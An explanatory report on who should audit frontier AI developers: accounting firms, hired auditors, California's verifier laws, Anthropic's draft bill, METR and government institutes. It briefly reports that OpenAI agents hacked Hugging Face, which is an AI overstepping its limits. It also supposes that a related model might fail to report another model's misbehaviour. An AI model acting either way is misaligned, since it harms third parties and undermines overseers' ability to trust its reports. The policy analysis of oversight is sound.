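| Timing | No fixed schedule | Every year | Every year |

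Homewood and colleagues, writing in 2025, suggest pairing a large accounting firm with a specialist AI evaluator. The four largest accounting firms have long experience of compliance reviews and of handling confidential information, but know little about advanced AI. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the technology, but had no experience of compliance reviews at the time. These assessments are the researchers' own judgements, since nobody has tested different reviewers on the same company.

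A reviewer must also turn vague promises into something checkable. In one of the paper's examples, a company wants its safety case (its argument that a model is safe) to remain accurate after release. It breaks this objective into specific controls, such as having two employees monitor the safety case, reviewing threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. A reviewer can then check a random sample of the controls and answer yes or no for each.

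This makes the result depend less on the reviewer's opinion. But the company or a firm it hires would write the controls, and the company would get a good result if they were easy. The two employees could attend every meeting and still not notice that the safety case was wrong.

Employees may follow the rules more carefully when they expect a reviewer, which makes a scheduled yearly review less representative of the rest of the year. That extra care would be useful just before a release, when mistakes matter most. But a review then could delay the release, so companies are likely to resist it.

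Even in the comprehensive version, the company decides in advance which areas are important enough to justify a delay, and it could accept only the findings it agrees with. Homewood and colleagues designed these reviews for companies that volunteer, which helps explain why the company keeps so much control. A legislature that wanted stronger reviews could take both decisions away from the company.

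Reviews also create security risks, because outsiders may see model weights or learn how a company protects them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The figure isn't specific to reviewers, but it is a reason to track which files they open and limit what each can see.

### Auditors that companies hire

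The White House accord and the Illinois law both rely on auditors hired by the developer. This is the quickest option because a company can sign a contract within weeks, whereas a new public body needs legislation, a budget and staff. Developers may also share more with a firm they chose and trust with their secrets.

The main objection is that a developer can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that auditors want to keep large clients, and that this pressure may be worse for small audit firms, which depend more on each client. They recommend choosing an auditor that doesn't also sell the developer consulting or model evaluations. They also argue that auditors have a reputation to protect. But an auditor's reputation suffers only if people find out that its report was wrong, which is unlikely if the report is secret.

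### Licensed private verifiers

California is trying to make private checkers more reliable by regulating them. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors.

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how to choose verifiers. It must consider their technical expertise, methods and conflicts of interest. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing them, for example if they misrepresent something in an audit report or have lapses in cybersecurity. A developer's customers would learn more about a verifier from a state designation than from the developer's own assurance that the verifier is competent.

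A verifier may charge the developer a normal market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result. This stops a developer from offering a bonus for a favourable report, but the developer can still hire someone else the next year. Suppose a verifier charges a flat $500,000 a year and hopes to keep a client for five years. An unfavourable report in the first year wouldn't change that year's fee, but it could cost the verifier $2 million in later fees. In Gujarat, auditors whom the regulator had certified and could strike off still reported false readings when plants chose and paid them.

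Developers also don't have to use a designated verifier. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as a voluntary and flexible framework. A developer benefits from taking part because a court may consider an audit that followed an identified standard if someone later sues over harm from the system. The law makes the audit relevant but not conclusive evidence.

AB 1405 is stricter in one respect, because it bars unregistered auditors from carrying out covered audits starting 1 January 2029, the state's deadline for setting up its registry, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Covered audits examine the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks, so an outside review of whether they do would probably count as a covered audit.

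OpenAI supported both bills. BSA, a trade association for software companies, argued that California's special rules for verifiers were premature while national and international standards were still developing. The timetable gives some support to this concern, because Illinois audits begin on the same day California's criteria are due. Developers may choose auditors for Illinois before California has designated any, and the two states could end up accepting different auditors. But developers are already hiring evaluators, so waiting for international standards would leave those evaluators without any rules on competence or independence.

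In August, legislators cut a proposed state commission and provisions for minimum safety standards from SB 813, and BSA welcomed both changes. As a result, California will assess who is fit to check AI developers but will not decide how safe their models must be.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic proposed a lighter system for evaluators in a confidential draft bill that it had shown to members of Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the US Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

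Under the draft, evaluators would have to register, so the government would know who is doing the work. They would not need a licence, which normally requires someone to check that they can do it. This would make more evaluators available quickly, which is an advantage when few exist, but it would also make it easier for a developer to find an inexperienced or lenient one.

An evaluator that found an "imminent" risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The government would also have to prove its case in court, according to *Anthropic to revise its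 leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The word "imminent" could exclude many useful findings. Suppose an evaluator concludes that safeguards are weak at a developer, and that the developer's next model, due in six months, could probably help someone make a biological weapon. The danger is serious, but a court might not consider it imminent. The evaluator might then have no duty to send an urgent report, and the government might have no power to act until shortly before release.

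The best argument for a high threshold is that it limits political abuse. Without one, an administration that disliked a company could use a vague safety concern to block its products. Requiring proof in court protects against this, though a bill could keep that requirement and still let the court act on risks that are likely but less immediate.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He writes that the draft would arguably make it harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model, and could discourage Congress from passing stronger rules later. The second concern is plausible, since legislators who have just passed an AI law may not want to revisit the subject soon.

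*Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that the criticism put Anthropic on the defensive. The company told Politico that the draft reflected proposals it had promoted openly since June, and called them "sensible policies". Stanciuc reports that Anthropic later admitted the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Rewriting that wording would not by itself change the rules for evaluators or the requirement of an imminent risk.

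### Nonprofit evaluators

Nonprofits such as METR have more experience testing advanced models than accounting firms do, and they have no shareholders who would profit from keeping a client. Ajeya Cotra of METR has argued for outside investigators who publish enough evidence for other scientists to check their work. SB 813's definition of an AI auditor includes nonprofits and universities, so nonprofits can also become licensed verifiers.

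Outside evaluators' independence is limited in practice. METR investigated after OpenAI agents hacked the AI site Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run the company's models. The model it used came from the same family as one involved in the attack.

A nonprofit can therefore refuse fees and still need expensive help from the company it is investigating. Using a related model is also risky, because it might make similar mistakes to the model under investigation or fail to report that model's misbehaviour. METR could reduce this risk by checking important findings by hand or with another company's model.

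The money would be easier to replace than the expertise. A state could easily pay for $400,000 of computing, and a levy on developers like New York's could cover many such investigations. Training enough skilled investigators would take longer. Homewood and colleagues consider limited capacity one of the main weaknesses of evaluation firms, and the work required by the White House accord and Illinois will strain that capacity further.

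### Government institutes and inspectors

Government institutes such as UK AISI could avoid depending on developers' fees, because their staff are paid from public funds whatever they find. They may also be able to use secret intelligence about weapons or cyberattacks that a private evaluator could not see. An institute that tests several companies' models can also compare them without worrying about losing a client.

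But like METR, an institute without legal powers needs companies to cooperate. A company that disliked its findings could give it less access to the next model. Governments may also have conflicts of interest. For example, StateScoop reports that California agencies have gained access to Anthropic's Claude tools, so the state is both a customer and a potential checker. A government that wants its national AI industry to grow may not welcome bad news about that industry's largest company.

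Ziosi wants government bodies to verify companies' claims, not just receive them. That is easier if the law lets officials demand evidence, as the EU's AI Act does for the European Commission. The Commission can require documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the model's source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. Unlike a company that hires its own auditor, a developer under investigation can't switch to a more lenient regulator or end the contract.

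An inspector with these powers still needs staff who understand what they are inspecting. AI companies can offer such people much higher salaries than most governments can, and the regulator in Gujarat showed that a legal power may achieve little without people to use it. Homewood and colleagues also warn that companies may record or share less if they expect detailed findings to reach a regulator or similar body. Penalties for withholding evidence could discourage this, but they would not help an inspector find a warning that employees had decided not to write down.
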